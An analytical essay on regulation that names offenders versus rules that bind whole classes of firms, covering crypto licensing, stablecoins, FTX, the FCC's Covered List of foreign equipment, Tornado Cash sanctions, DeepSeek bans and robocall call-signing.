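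The BitLicense would not have stopped Silk Road. The site held buyers' bitcoins until their drugs arrived, so it would probably have needed a licence, but its operator already risked life in prison for selling drugs and would not have applied. There is a better argument for licensing the firms that turned his customers' dollars into bitcoin. Charlie Shrem ran one of them, BitInstant, in New York. Federal agents arrested him two days before the January hearings, and he later pleaded guilty to aiding an unlicensed business that sold bitcoin to Silk Road's users. State examiners might have noticed that trade sooner. But the US Treasury had already announced in March 2013 that federal money-laundering rules applied to bitcoin exchangers, which is partly why prosecutors could charge Shrem. The BitLicense therefore added little against Silk Road, and most of its value, if it has been worth its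 cost, lies in protecting customers from another failure like Mt. Gox's.

### TerraUSD and the GENIUS Act

A stablecoin is a token designed to keep a fixed price, normally one dollar. Most issuers try to do this by holding a dollar's worth of cash or government debt for each token. TerraUSD, created by Do Kwon's company Terraform Labs, instead let anyone exchange one TerraUSD for a dollar's worth of a sister token, Luna, or make the exchange in reverse. If TerraUSD slipped to 98 cents, a trader could buy one, swap it for a dollar's worth of Luna and make two cents. Each such trade removed a TerraUSD from circulation, which tended to push the price back up.

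The swap worked only while people wanted Luna. Redeeming 80 TerraUSD created one new Luna when Luna traded at $80, but 8,000 when it traded at one cent. When holders rushed to redeem TerraUSD in May 2022, the new Luna they received caused Luna's price to collapse, leaving nothing to support TerraUSD. The two tokens lost about $40 billion within days.

In November 2021, a group of federal regulators asked Congress to let only insured banks issue stablecoins. They were thinking mainly of coins backed by reserves. On 10 May 2022, while TerraUSD was still falling, Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen cited it to senators as an illustration of the risks that called for a law. This closely fits Kingdon's account, in which advocates attach existing proposals to new problems. TerraUSD was an algorithmic stablecoin, so its fall helped advance a proposal meant mainly for a different design.

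The House negotiators' draft of September 2022 directly addressed TerraUSD's failure with a two-year ban on new "endogenously collateralized" stablecoins, meaning those that rely solely on another token from the same creator to hold their price. They defined the ban narrowly so that it covered TerraUSD's design but not Dai, a stablecoin backed by cryptocurrencies that its creators do not issue. The main House stablecoin bills of 2023 and 2025 kept the ban.

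The GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed on 18 July 2025, dropped it. Congress kept only a study, due from the Treasury within a year. The Act relies instead on a general licence. Only approved issuers may issue a "payment stablecoin" in the United States, and they must back every token with cash, short-term government debt or similar assets. Its main provisions take effect by 18 January 2027.

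Kwon could not have obtained such a licence for TerraUSD, but he might not have needed one. The Act defines a payment stablecoin partly by the issuer's obligation to redeem it for a fixed amount of money, whereas TerraUSD holders could redeem theirs only for Luna, through software. A lawyer could argue that such a token falls outside the definition, in which case its maker could not market it as a payment stablecoin but exchanges might still be free to list it. The discarded ban would have dealt with a second TerraUSD more directly, and would not have depended on anyone detecting a lie. Kwon, who pleaded guilty to fraud in 2025, had credited the software with restoring TerraUSD's peg in 2021, when a trading firm had secretly bought the token to prop it up.

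Banks have since pressed Congress to widen the law's scope on a different point, the rewards that crypto exchanges offer customers for holding stablecoins. The GENIUS Act forbids issuers to pay interest but still allows exchanges to offer these rewards, and community banks fear that this will drain their deposits. TerraUSD's failure gives their case some support, since much of the coin's growth came from a lending service that paid nearly 20% a year. But the banks' own reason is competition for deposits, which would exist even if TerraUSD had never failed.

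### FTX and the bill its founder supported

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange based in the Bahamas, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022 after it could not pay customers who tried to withdraw their money. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had let his trading firm, Alameda Research, use billions of dollars of customer funds, which left FTX about $8 billion short. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

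The Senate already had a bill, the Digital Commodities Consumer Protection Act, which Debbie Stabenow, a Democrat, and John Boozman, a Republican, had introduced in August 2022. It would have given the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American derivatives regulator, authority over exchanges that sell bitcoin and similar tokens. Bankman-Fried lobbied for it. In October he also published proposed industry standards that would have required licences for some websites offering access to decentralised finance (DeFi), which is trading and lending software that runs without a company holding the customers' assets. DeFi competes with exchanges like FTX, and its developers accused him of trying to license his rivals out of business. The suspicion is reasonable, because the fixed costs of a licence weigh more heavily on small firms, but he may simply have been willing to concede a great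 deal to get a federal licence.

After FTX collapsed, Sam Bankman-Fried's support for the bill became a liability. The two senators kept pushing for it, but it expired in January 2023. His support is little evidence of the bill's merits or faults. The bill would have required exchanges to keep customers' property separate from their own, the duty FTX violated most flagrantly.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat and a leading critic of cryptocurrency, said almost at once that FTX's collapse showed how much of the industry was "smoke and mirrors". John Ray, the insolvency specialist who took over FTX, instead described "old-fashioned embezzlement" to a House committee in December 2022. Ray was right about how the money disappeared, but that doesn't show the industry was sound, because embezzlement is easier at an unsupervised firm that holds billions of dollars for strangers.

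The European Union had settled the main terms of its cryptocurrency rules before FTX collapsed in November 2022. The European Commission proposed the Markets in Crypto-Assets regulation in September 2020, largely in response to Facebook's plan for its own currency, and negotiators agreed the main terms in June 2022. Parliament's final vote came in April 2023, so FTX's collapse could speed up the regulation's passage but barely change its scope. The regulation binds firms that issue tokens to the public and firms that hold or trade them for customers. Exchanges must keep clients' assets separate and may not trade on their own platforms for their own account. These rules closely match FTX's misconduct, which is some evidence that competent drafters could foresee it without the FTX case. The rules would have protected Europeans only if they applied to the company holding the money, and a foreign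 firm may still serve a European who approaches it unprompted.

### What FTX contributes to the 2026 bill

Boozman now chairs the Senate Agriculture Committee and is again promoting a bill that would put exchanges under the CFTC. The bill, the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, would also divide tokens between the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares and bonds. In a joint sheet, *Myth vs. Fact* (2026), Boozman and the Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, match eight of FTX's failures to clauses in the bill and argue that it would have let the CFTC stop the fraud quickly. The Crypto Council for Innovation, an industry group, covers the same eight in *How Clarity Would Have Protected Americans from FTX* (2026) and adds a ninth, the customers' weak position in the bankruptcy. Its opening lines combine the industry's two positions, that the losses came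 from "straightforward fraud" and that a regulatory gap made the fraud possible.

Some of the clauses would have been much harder for Bankman-Fried to evade than others.

| What FTX did | Clause in the bill | Would it have held? |
|---|---|---|
| Held all customer assets itself | A separate, regulated custodian must hold them | Probably. FTX could not easily have spent coins that another firm held. |
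| Spent customers' money | The exchange and its affiliates may not use it | Not alone. Taking the money was already a crime. |
| Gave Alameda special trading privileges | Exchanges and affiliates may not trade on their own platform for profit | Partly. The bill allows trading that supplies liquidity, and Alameda did that for FTX. |
| Hid an $8 billion hole | Minimum resources, audits and CFTC examinations; an exchange's own tokens do not count | Perhaps. An accounting firm had already approved FTX's 2021 accounts. |
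| Operated from the Bahamas | Any exchange serving American customers must register | Doubtful. FTX's main exchange officially refused Americans, who had a separate one. |

The last row shows the weakest point in the sponsors' claim. Scott and Boozman write that FTX.com "would have been required to register", but only an exchange that serves Americans has that duty, and FTX.com could have said that it served none. Prosecutors might have shown that some Americans used it anyway, but they would still have been arguing the point while the money went missing.

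The supervised parts of FTX provide better evidence. The Crypto Council for Innovation points out that FTX's affiliates registered with the CFTC and the SEC lost no customer assets. Customers in Japan, where regulators had tightened the rules on exchanges after Mt. Gox, could withdraw their money again in early 2023. New Yorkers could not open accounts at FTX's American exchange because it had no BitLicense. Silk Road had helped to justify the BitLicense rule, but the rule's best-known benefit was protecting them from FTX. These cases suggest that supervising custody works where it applies. It is also possible that Bankman-Fried took the money from wherever there was no supervision, and that he would have lied to supervisors if they had been everywhere.

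Even so, licensing every exchange looks worthwhile given the stakes. If 100 exchanges each spent $10 million a year on compliance, a figure chosen only for illustration, the total would be $1 billion a year, and the rule would break even by preventing one $8 billion loss every eight years. FTX is good evidence for a duty on firms that hold other people's money, but it is no evidence about software that never holds any, and much of the disagreement over the bill's scope concerns such software. Scott and Boozman promise to leave alone developers who do not control customer funds. *FACT SHEET*, a paper on the July 2026 text by Warren's aides on the Senate Banking Committee minority staff, objects that the bill covers too little. It says the bill would exempt businesses tied to DeFi platforms from money-laundering duties even if they earn millions from the trades, and would leave some mixers,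 services that disguise where coins came from, beyond the reach of sanctions.

They do not mention FTX. Their notorious case is the president, whose crypto income they put at more than $1.4 billion, and they want the bill to stop him from earning more while he sets the industry's rules. That case proved more useful than FTX in 2026. The House had passed the bill by 294 to 134 in July 2025, and in a second sheet, *The Clarity Act* (2026), the Crypto Council for Innovation stresses that 78 Democrats voted for it. The Senate Banking Committee approved it by 15 to 9 in May 2026. But the law firm Steptoe, in *Clarity Delayed*, attributes the delay in the following months mainly to disputes over stablecoin rewards and ethics rules, neither of which concerns stolen deposits.

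Having a draft ready did not get the crypto bill through the Senate once the politics had changed. On 15 September 2026 a motion to open debate on it failed by 49 votes to 50, when it needed 60. Every Democrat opposed the motion, along with four Republicans. Sledge (2026), in *Crypto Darling Gillibrand’s 11th-Hour Flip-Flop Helps Block Trump Crypto Bill*, reports that Kirsten Gillibrand, one of the industry's most outspoken Senate supporters, lobbied fellow Democrats for the bill and then voted against it. Sledge attributes the reluctance of moderates like her to the scale of Trump's profits. Davis-Diver (2026), in *The Big Crypto Whiff*, notes that heavy spending on the midterm elections did not save the bill.

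The bill expires on 3 January 2027 unless the Senate acts, and Daodu (2026), in *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, thinks the Senate is unlikely to do so. Democrats take control of both chambers that month. Two House Democrats, Steven Horsford and Josh Gottheimer, have raised the possibility of a new version in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Horsford, Gottheimer Point to Possible New CLARITY Act Version in 2027* (2026). Meanwhile, the agencies are using their existing powers. A presidential working group told the SEC and the CFTC in July 2025 not to wait for Congress, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Daniel, Sibbitt and colleagues (2026), in *Cloture Filed on CLARITY Act Motion to Proceed*, reported that the CFTC would advance its own crypto rules whether or not the bill passed.

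## Rules that name the offender: Huawei, DJI and Tornado Cash

Crypto licences bind classes of firms, so lawmakers argue about where each class ends. A government can avoid that argument by naming a specific target. An official body puts a firm, a person or even a computer address on a list, and dealing with that target becomes unlawful.

Rules that name an offender mostly impose duties on other people. When the Office of Foreign Assets Control, the US Treasury's sanctions office, lists a person or company, Americans may no longer pay it, sell to it or release its property. The listed party is often abroad and may ignore the listing, but that hardly matters if it needs American banks, shops or phone companies, which do obey. A rule aimed at one company can also be expensive for honest customers who already depend on it.

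Naming a party is as precise as any order against a proven offender, provided that officials examine evidence about the party before listing it. But a list misses offenders it doesn't name, and those it does name can try to evade it by changing their names. In May 2022 the Treasury sanctioned Blender, a service that North Korean hackers had used to launder stolen bitcoin. A very similar service called Sinbad opened that autumn, and the analytics firm Elliptic concluded that the same people probably ran it. The Treasury did not list Sinbad until November 2023.

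The US Constitution also limits laws that name their targets, because it forbids bills of attainder, which are statutes that punish an identified party without a trial. In 1946 the Supreme Court relied on this prohibition to strike down a law that stopped the pay of three named government employees whom a House committee considered subversive. Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus maker, and Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, sued over statutes that named them. They lost, in 2018 and 2020, because the judges saw the bans on government purchases as protection for federal networks and not as punishment. The constitutional prohibition applies to legislatures, so a company that an agency lists has to raise other objections, usually that the agency exceeded its powers or gave no adequate reasons.

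### Huawei, ZTE and the Covered List

In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee warned American phone companies against buying from Huawei or ZTE, another Chinese maker of network equipment. The suspicion rested partly on ZTE's illegal shipments of American technology to Iran, to which it pleaded guilty in 2017, and partly on Chinese law, which can require Chinese firms to help state intelligence. Congress barred federal agencies from buying the two firms' equipment in 2018. Corrigan (2024), a Georgetown University researcher, told a congressional advisory commission that agencies had only slowly begun to carry out such bans.

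A law enacted in March 2020 required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone networks and devices that emit radio waves, to publish a list of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. The FCC put Huawei, ZTE and three Chinese makers of cameras and radios on this Covered List in March 2021. At first the listing mainly stopped phone companies from spending federal subsidies on the equipment. From late 2022 the FCC also refused to authorise new models, and nearly every electronic device needs authorisation to be sold in the United States.

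Even this narrow rule was expensive. Congress set aside $1.9 billion to help phone companies, many of them small and rural, remove Huawei and ZTE equipment. The companies' approved claims came to nearly $5 billion, and Congress did not provide the rest until December 2024. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that the rule does too little because equipment authorised before the listings is still legal to use.

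The list has grown a great deal since then. The table follows the text that the FCC (2026) published on 20 August 2026.

| Date | Addition | What brings a product or service in |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Equipment from Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua | Its maker, and for the last three firms its use in security-related settings |
| 2022 to 2024 | Kaspersky software; services from four Chinese phone companies | Its supplier |
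| December 2025 | Drones and their critical components | Production in any foreign country |
| December 2025 | Communications and video equipment from DJI and Autel, two Chinese drone makers | Its maker |
| March 2026 | Home routers | Production in any foreign country |
| July 2026 | International phone services from Digitalsystem Technology | Its supplier |
| July 2026 | Power inverters and advanced robots | Production in any foreign country |

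The FCC has also widened the reach of the older entries, which name specific firms. A listing covers a firm's subsidiaries and affiliates as well as the firm itself. According to *Covered List Roundup*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, since 13 October 2026 the FCC has also refused certain devices from any maker in any country if they contain "logic-bearing" components from a listed firm. Within two weeks it had blocked two products because they contained chips from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary. Wiley points out that manufacturers have no central list of the firms whose components trigger the ban, so a company can break it without knowing.

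### How a measure against DJI came to bind every foreign drone

Congress originally meant to target DJI, the world's largest drone maker, by name. A defence act of December 2024 gave security agencies a year to decide whether equipment from DJI and Autel posed an unacceptable risk. If no agency decided, the FCC had to list both firms. The act also covered companies that make drones under licence from either firm. This was sensible, because a Texas company called Anzu Robotics was already selling a drone based on a DJI design.

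According to DroneXL's *DJI takes FCC to court* (2026), DJI wrote to five agencies in March, June and December 2025 asking them to examine its products, but none began a review. Instead, a group of agencies convened by the White House sent the FCC a determination on 21 December, two days before the deadline. The FCC acted on it the next day, listing DJI and Autel along with every foreign-made drone and every foreign-made critical component, including batteries and motors.

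The determination, reproduced in the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025), cites hostile use and dependence on imports. Drug cartels smuggle fentanyl with drones, attackers might fly them into crowds at the World Cup or the Olympics, and a foreign government could collect the data they record or disable them through a software update. The agencies also argued that American drone makers could not meet wartime demand if they relied on foreign parts.

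These two kinds of reason justify bans of different scope. If the worry is that a government can order its companies to spy, the natural ban covers makers under that government's control. The determination refers only to the laws of "certain" foreign countries, and a Norwegian drone doesn't raise that worry. The ban also does little about smuggling, because a cartel can buy its drones in Mexico, where it needs no authorisation from the FCC. But if the worry is dependence on foreign suppliers, basing the ban on place of production is close to ideal, because even a friendly supplier can fail in a war and a ban on DJI alone might send its customers to another Chinese factory. The ban's extra breadth therefore makes most sense as industrial policy, which the notorious cases of spying and smuggling helped to justify.

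The FCC began to narrow the rule just over two weeks after the listing, when it exempted drones that the Pentagon had already vetted and products that meet the Buy American standard. To meet that standard, a product must be made in the United States, and domestic components must account for more than 65% of its component costs. Both exemptions now run until January 2028. Officials approved the first individual applicants, including the Norwegian company ScoutDI, in March 2026 and later exempted toy drones. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*, a law firm's overview, treats the early changes as corrections to an overbroad ban. Models that the FCC authorised before the listing can stay on sale, so the ban mainly affects people who want to sell or buy new models.

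DJI has had more success in court against a list that names it. Godoy and Freifeld (2026), in *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon’s blacklist*, explain that the Defense Department cannot sign contracts with firms on the Pentagon's separate list of "Chinese military companies". On 14 August 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected three of DJI's four objections to its listing. It accepted the fourth because the Pentagon had blacked out its whole explanation of how DJI contributes to China's defence industry. McNabb (2026), in *Appeals Court Partially Reverses Ruling in DJI Challenge to Pentagon Designation*, reports that the court sent that point back to the lower court. DJI stays on the list in the meantime.

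DJI could contest the finding about it, but a listing of all foreign drones contains no finding about any particular company, so an importer who wants to overturn it has to challenge the judgment about the whole category. Challengers also face a procedural obstacle. In February 2026 DJI (2026) asked a different appeals court to review the FCC's decision to list its products, arguing that the agency had exceeded its authority, skipped required procedures and violated the Fifth Amendment. The FCC (2026) asked the court to dismiss the case as premature, because agency staff had made the decision and DJI first had to appeal to the full Commission. Both drone entries remained on the August list. *Tip of the Spear* (Goel, Inman and colleagues, 2026) calls the mechanism "brutally fast, flexible and hard to judicially unwind".

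### Routers and the company in the footnotes

Concerns about TP-Link, which sells a large share of American home routers, led to the router ban. The company grew out of a Chinese firm, now has its headquarters in California, and says it makes the products it sells in America in Vietnam. By late 2024 several federal departments were investigating it and considering a ban on its routers. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the administration had shelved that ban ahead of a summit with China's president. A month later the FCC listed home routers produced in any foreign country.

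TP-Link's name appears only in the footnotes of the determination that the FCC (2026) published with the listing. It is in the headline of a news story and a web address that the agencies cite to show that most American routers come from abroad. The ban applies "regardless of the nationality of the producer".

The determination's main evidence is three hacking campaigns that American officials attribute to China: Volt Typhoon, Flax Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. In Volt Typhoon, hackers hid inside the networks of American utilities and transport systems, apparently so that they could disrupt those services in a crisis. In Flax Typhoon, hackers took over more than 200,000 routers, cameras and other devices and used them to disguise their attacks. In Salt Typhoon, hackers broke into phone companies.

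These campaigns show how much harm insecure routers can do, but they support the choice of marker less well. When the FBI cleaned up the routers used in Volt Typhoon, it said most were models from Cisco and Netgear, both American brands, and were vulnerable because the makers had stopped updating them. Salt Typhoon relied heavily on the large routers inside phone companies' networks, while the ban covers only home routers. A rule requiring years of security updates would have matched the evidence better. The ban leaves existing routers in place, and if it makes new ones more expensive or scarcer, some households will keep their unpatched routers longer.

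Still, there is a reasonable case for a broad rule. A ban on Chinese-made routers would miss those TP-Link makes in Vietnam, and a ban on Chinese companies would lead to a long dispute over whether a California company counts as Chinese. A ban on TP-Link by name could push its customers to another maker with the same weaknesses. Listing all foreign routers avoids these problems, but that covers almost the entire market, as the title of Hively's *There isn't a single consumer Wi-Fi router that is 100% American-made* (2026) suggests.

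Much of the narrowing then comes from the approvals. To get one, a company must disclose its owners, its directors' nationalities, every component and the origin of its software, and submit a dated plan to move production to the United States. Approvals last up to 18 months. Netgear has one, and in September 2026 Asus, a Taiwanese company, received permission to introduce new models until March 2028. *Another big name gets the green light to keep selling foreign-made routers* (Oberoi, 2026) describes TP-Link as a notable holdout. In October the FCC turned TP-Link away again, alleging inaccurate documents and routers that exceeded power limits (Hill, 2026, *FCC rebuffs TP-Link again as it attempts to sell Wi-Fi 8 gear*).

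The ban on every foreign router now works partly as a ban on TP-Link, although its rivals have to pay for the paperwork and promise new factories. Officials get the effect of naming TP-Link without having to prove anything about it in public. Because companies must also move production, a perfectly secure router can fail to qualify.

The Technology Policy Institute (2026), a Washington research group, contrasts this with the FCC's handling of Huawei and ZTE between 2019 and 2022, which it considers more targeted, more carefully designed and more likely to survive a legal challenge. The drone and router listings each took effect within three days of the FCC receiving a determination from security agencies. The FCC holds that the law then gives it no choice but to act, so it saw no reason to ask for comments first.

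CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications firms, estimates that the year's Covered List actions will cost $5.3 billion over five years, or about $7.7 billion if the FCC adopts further proposed rules. The association has an interest in a high estimate, but even a cost of around $1 billion a year would be small if the listings prevented a serious attack on the power grid. The break-even test therefore depends on how likely they are to prevent one, and nobody appears to have published an estimate of that likelihood.

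Officials can find a better marker quickly when they look for one, as they did with power inverters, which turn the direct current from solar panels and batteries into the alternating current that homes use. The FCC listed foreign-made inverters on 28 July 2026 because an adversary might control them remotely and disrupt the electricity supply. Three weeks later it limited the entry to inverters that can feed the grid and that have, or can accept, a communications link. The Pentagon had concluded that the others could cause only local trouble. The change made the rule more precise with almost no loss of coverage. The FCC also dropped inverters that qualify for a tax credit for domestic production, although that criterion has much less to do with hacking.

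### Tornado Cash and the limits of listing software

Naming the offender works differently when the target is a tool, such as a cryptocurrency mixer. Bitcoin and Ethereum record every payment in public, so anyone can follow stolen coins from one address to the next. A mixer breaks the trail by pooling many people's coins and paying each person back at a new address. The mixer Blender was a business whose operator held the coins. Tornado Cash replaced the operator with smart contracts, which are programs that run automatically on the Ethereum network.

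A Tornado Cash user paid a fixed amount, for example 100 ether, into a pool and submitted a scrambled version of a secret code. Later the user could withdraw the same amount to a new address by giving a mathematical proof of knowing the code behind one of the deposits, without revealing which one. Onlookers could tell only that the money belonged to one of the depositors. In 2020 the developers permanently gave up their power to change the main pools, so nobody has since been able to alter them or switch them off.

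The Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash on 8 August 2022, listing its website and dozens of Ethereum addresses. It said people had laundered more than $7 billion through the service since 2019, including over $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, a team of North Korean state hackers. Elliptic could identify only about $1.5 billion of criminal money. The Treasury's figure was close to the total that had passed through the service, so perhaps a fifth of its use by value was demonstrably criminal. The true share was probably higher because some crime goes undetected.

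By those figures, a listing that seemed to name one offender restricted a large group of mostly unidentified users. Some had ordinary reasons for privacy. One American had used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine without exposing his finances to Russian hackers. After the listing, somebody used Tornado Cash to send small, unsolicited amounts of ether to celebrities, which technically made them parties to a forbidden transaction.

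In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, six Tornado Cash users sued with funding from the exchange Coinbase. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled that the Treasury could not sanction the service's unalterable contracts. The 1977 sanctions statute lets the president block property in which a foreign person has an interest. The judges reasoned that the contracts were not property because nobody could own them or stop others from using them. They also found that the contracts were not services, because they run without any further work by their makers. The judges added that the listing had not stopped North Korean hackers from using the contracts, and they left it to Congress to update the law. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025.

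While the listing lasted, use of Tornado Cash fell but never stopped. The analytics firm Chainalysis found that the money flowing into the service fell by 68% in the first 30 days. In *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Brownworth, Durfee, Lee and Martin (2024) found an immediate and lasting drop in the number of transactions and the variety of users. Many of the operators who assemble Ethereum's blocks of transactions began to leave out those involving Tornado Cash, but the few that still accepted them were enough to keep the service running. By March 2024 Elliptic was reporting that the Lazarus Group had returned to Tornado Cash after the authorities shut down Sinbad.

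The drop may still have hurt criminals. A mixer hides each user among the others, so a thief who is one of 1,000 depositors is much harder to identify than one of 100. When law-abiding people left, the thieves who remained had fewer users to hide among. If that was the main benefit, the listing worked because it burdened innocent users, and a more narrowly targeted one would have achieved less.

Prosecutors meanwhile pursued the people who had built the service. Roman Storm, one of its American developers, stood trial in New York in July 2025. Prosecutors argued that he had run and profited from a business he knew was serving thieves, while his lawyers said he had written software he could not control. In August the jury convicted him of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business. It could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate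 sanctions, which left prosecutors free to try him again on both. A criminal trial is the most precise measure available, because twelve jurors must agree on what one person knew and did. But this one did not stop the pools, which kept running throughout.

### A rule for every mixer

In October 2023 the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network proposed a different approach. It declared international cryptocurrency mixing a class of transactions of "primary money laundering concern", the first time it had used this power against a class of transactions instead of a particular bank or country. The proposed rule would require banks, exchanges and similar intermediaries to keep records and report transactions when they know, suspect or have reason to suspect that foreign mixing is involved, but it would not ban mixing.

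A rule like this still applies when a mixer changes its name, since an exchange would have to report coins from Sinbad as well as Blender. It also avoids the question on which the Treasury lost *Van Loon*, because it places the duty on exchanges, which can be regulated regardless of who owns the mixing software. Its weakness is its broad definition of mixing, which includes splitting a payment into several parts and using an address only once. Many careful bitcoin users do these things routinely. Coinbase complained that the proposal had no minimum amount and would bury investigators in useless reports.

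That criticism of the draft seems fair, though a reporting minimum and a tighter definition would answer most of it. With those changes, a reporting duty would probably be a better response to North Korean laundering than a list of addresses, but it would catch nothing until the coins reached an intermediary that had to comply. The rule was still a proposal in July 2025, when the presidential working group on digital assets advised the Treasury to consider what to do with it next.

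### DeepSeek and other Chinese AI models

Measures against DeepSeek have widened much as those against DJI did, although so far mainly for government use. DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company whose R1 model became famous in January 2025 because it nearly matched the best American models at a reported fraction of the cost. Within weeks, Texas, New York and several other states had barred its app from government devices, and members of Congress had introduced a federal bill that named it. A second bill, in June 2025, would have kept AI from any company under the control of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea out of federal agencies. The defence act that became law in December 2025 combines the two approaches for the Pentagon and its contractors. It names DeepSeek and the investment fund behind it, and also covers AI from other companies based in those four countries.

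These measures did not stop private Americans from using DeepSeek's models. A ban would be hard to enforce because DeepSeek publishes the models for anyone to download, and a copy on an American server keeps working whatever happens to the company.

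## Rules that bind every phone company: illegal robocalls

The FCC's equipment bans name a maker or a country. Robocalls are automated calls that play a recorded or artificial voice, and the agency first fought illegal ones by punishing individual callers. In May 2018 it fined Adrian Abramovich, a Miami telemarketer, $120 million, its largest penalty at the time. *FCC Imposes Record-Setting $120 Million Fine for Spoofed Robocall Campaign*, an account by the law firm Kelley Drye, reports that he made more than 96 million calls in three months of 2016.

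Abramovich used spoofing, which makes a false number appear on the recipient's phone, so his calls seemed to come from nearby. A recording offered a deal from a company such as Marriott or TripAdvisor, and anyone who pressed 1 reached salespeople for a Mexican resort chain that paid Abramovich for the calls. The FCC rejected his argument that he had not intended any harm, according to *TCPA Regulatory Update* (2018), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz.

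The Senate Commerce Committee subpoenaed Abramovich in April 2018 after he declined an invitation to testify. In the committee's hearing transcript, *Abusive Robocalls and How We Can Stop Them* (2024), Senator Richard Blumenthal tells him, "You have become the face of this problem." Abramovich replied that he was no kingpin and that regulators had pursued other callers with as much volume or more. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but his share of robocalls was small. He made about 32 million calls a month, while the FCC estimated about 3 billion robocalls for March 2018 (Mintz 2018), so stopping him would have removed roughly 1% of them.

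### Why fining callers did little

Robocalling is so cheap that a caller needs very few victims to make a profit. Free software can dial thousands of numbers over the internet from any country. If each call costs a tenth of a cent, a million calls cost $1,000, and one victim who loses $1,500 more than covers the cost. Spoofing hides the caller from both victims and the police.

Even when the FCC identified and fined a caller, it rarely collected the money. It cannot sue to collect its own fines and must ask the Justice Department to do so. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2019 that the FCC had imposed $208.4 million in robocall fines since 2015 and collected $6,790. Morris (2018) had predicted in *Why a $120 Million Fine Will Do Nothing to Stop Robocalls* that the Abramovich penalty would make no difference.

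A ban on all robocalls would have caught legitimate callers. Senator John Thune, who chaired the hearing, pointed out that pharmacies use robocalls to say a prescription is ready and carmakers use them to announce safety recalls. According to Sovern's *Not Even Robocallers Like Getting Robocalls*, consumer lawyer Margot Saunders testified that only two of the top twenty robocallers were considered scammers. Capital One, a bank, was first on the list.

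Abramovich proposed a different target, writing in testimony quoted by Fortune (2018) that "clearly regulation needs to address the carriers and providers." He told the senators that some phone companies openly advertised services for large numbers of very short calls, which in practice means robocalls. His proposal to regulate phone companies was self-serving, but it was also a good one, because every robocaller needs a phone company to put the calls on the network.

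### Signing every call

Congress moved much of the duty to carriers in the TRACED Act, which President Trump signed on 30 December 2019. The Act raised penalties for callers, but it mainly required phone companies to adopt a system called STIR/SHAKEN by 30 June 2021. The industry had already designed the system and, in 2018, set up a body to run it, so senators had a finished solution available when public anger peaked. According to that body's annual report (STI-GA, 2026), carriers wanted to manage the system themselves so that they could change it quickly.

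A signed call works like a sealed letter:

1. The originating carrier, which puts the caller on the network, writes a short digital record of the calling number and how much it knows about the caller. It signs the record with a secret key that only it holds.
2. Each carrier along the route passes the signed record on with the call.
3. The last carrier looks up the first carrier's public key and uses it to check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has changed the number. It can then connect the call, label it as likely spam or block it.

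The originating carrier gives the call one of three grades. The table lists the grades alongside figures from TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). TransNexus sells call-signing software and collects the figures from hundreds of carriers.

| Grade | What the originating carrier vouches for | Share of calls with this grade that were robocalls, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer, and the customer has the right to use the number | 1.6% |
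| B | It knows the customer but not whether the customer may use the number | 3.8% |
| C | It knows neither, for example because the call came from abroad | 7.8% |

A call graded C is about five times as likely to be a robocall as one graded A, so the grade is of some use to the carrier that delivers the call. But more than nine in ten C calls are not robocalls, so a carrier that blocked them all would mostly cut off ordinary people. A call graded A can also be fraudulent, because a swindler who legitimately rents a number and calls from it is entitled to an A.

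### Where the chain breaks

The signature can travel only over internet-based networks, so a call loses it if any part of the route uses an older type of network. The TRACED Act exempts those older networks. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025) found that only 38.0% of calls arrived with a signature, the lowest share in 18 months. By August 2026 the share had reached a record 54.8%. TNS (2026), which analyses call traffic, found that about 85% of the traffic between the seven largest carriers has a signature, compared with about 20% for the rest.

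Such gaps make signing much less useful. If nearly all honest calls arrived signed, the last carrier could treat an unsigned call as suspect, but it can't when 45% of calls arrive unsigned. This is the best argument for binding every carrier, including those whose customers have never made an illegal call, because each honest carrier that signs makes it harder for dishonest ones to hide. The gaps also give dishonest carriers a reason to route calls through old equipment, and TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025* (2025) raises the suspicion that some already do so on purpose.

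Carriers also give calls grades they don't deserve. In May 2026 the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal for stricter rules, collected the evidence on how many illegal calls have signatures:

- One firm that verifies callers, Numeracle, told the FCC that 48% of illegal calls have an A.
- The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that faked the numbers of 47 large banks, shops and healthcare providers, and more than half had an A or a B.
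- ZipDX, a company that tracks illegal calls, reported that in about 65% of the cases in which investigators traced a call back to its source, the originating carrier had signed it.

Some of these carriers are dishonest, and others don't know enough about the caller. A business may rent its number from one company and place calls through another, which cannot easily check that the number belongs to the customer. Resellers, who buy phone service in bulk and sell it on, add another layer between the caller and the carrier that signs the call.

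Foreign callers have found a way around their low grade too. According to the bankers' association, most illegal calls start inside the United States, because the callers set up American phone companies to place them. These companies connect anyone who answers to a scammer overseas.

### Who had to comply, and when

The FCC gave carriers with 100,000 lines or fewer extra time, until June 2023, to start signing calls. It then found that small carriers without their own networks were likely sources of illegal calls, and moved their deadline up to June 2022. Small carriers with their own networks, many of them rural, kept the 2023 deadline. Size alone was a poor criterion for the extension because it gave more time to some of the firms that most needed oversight.

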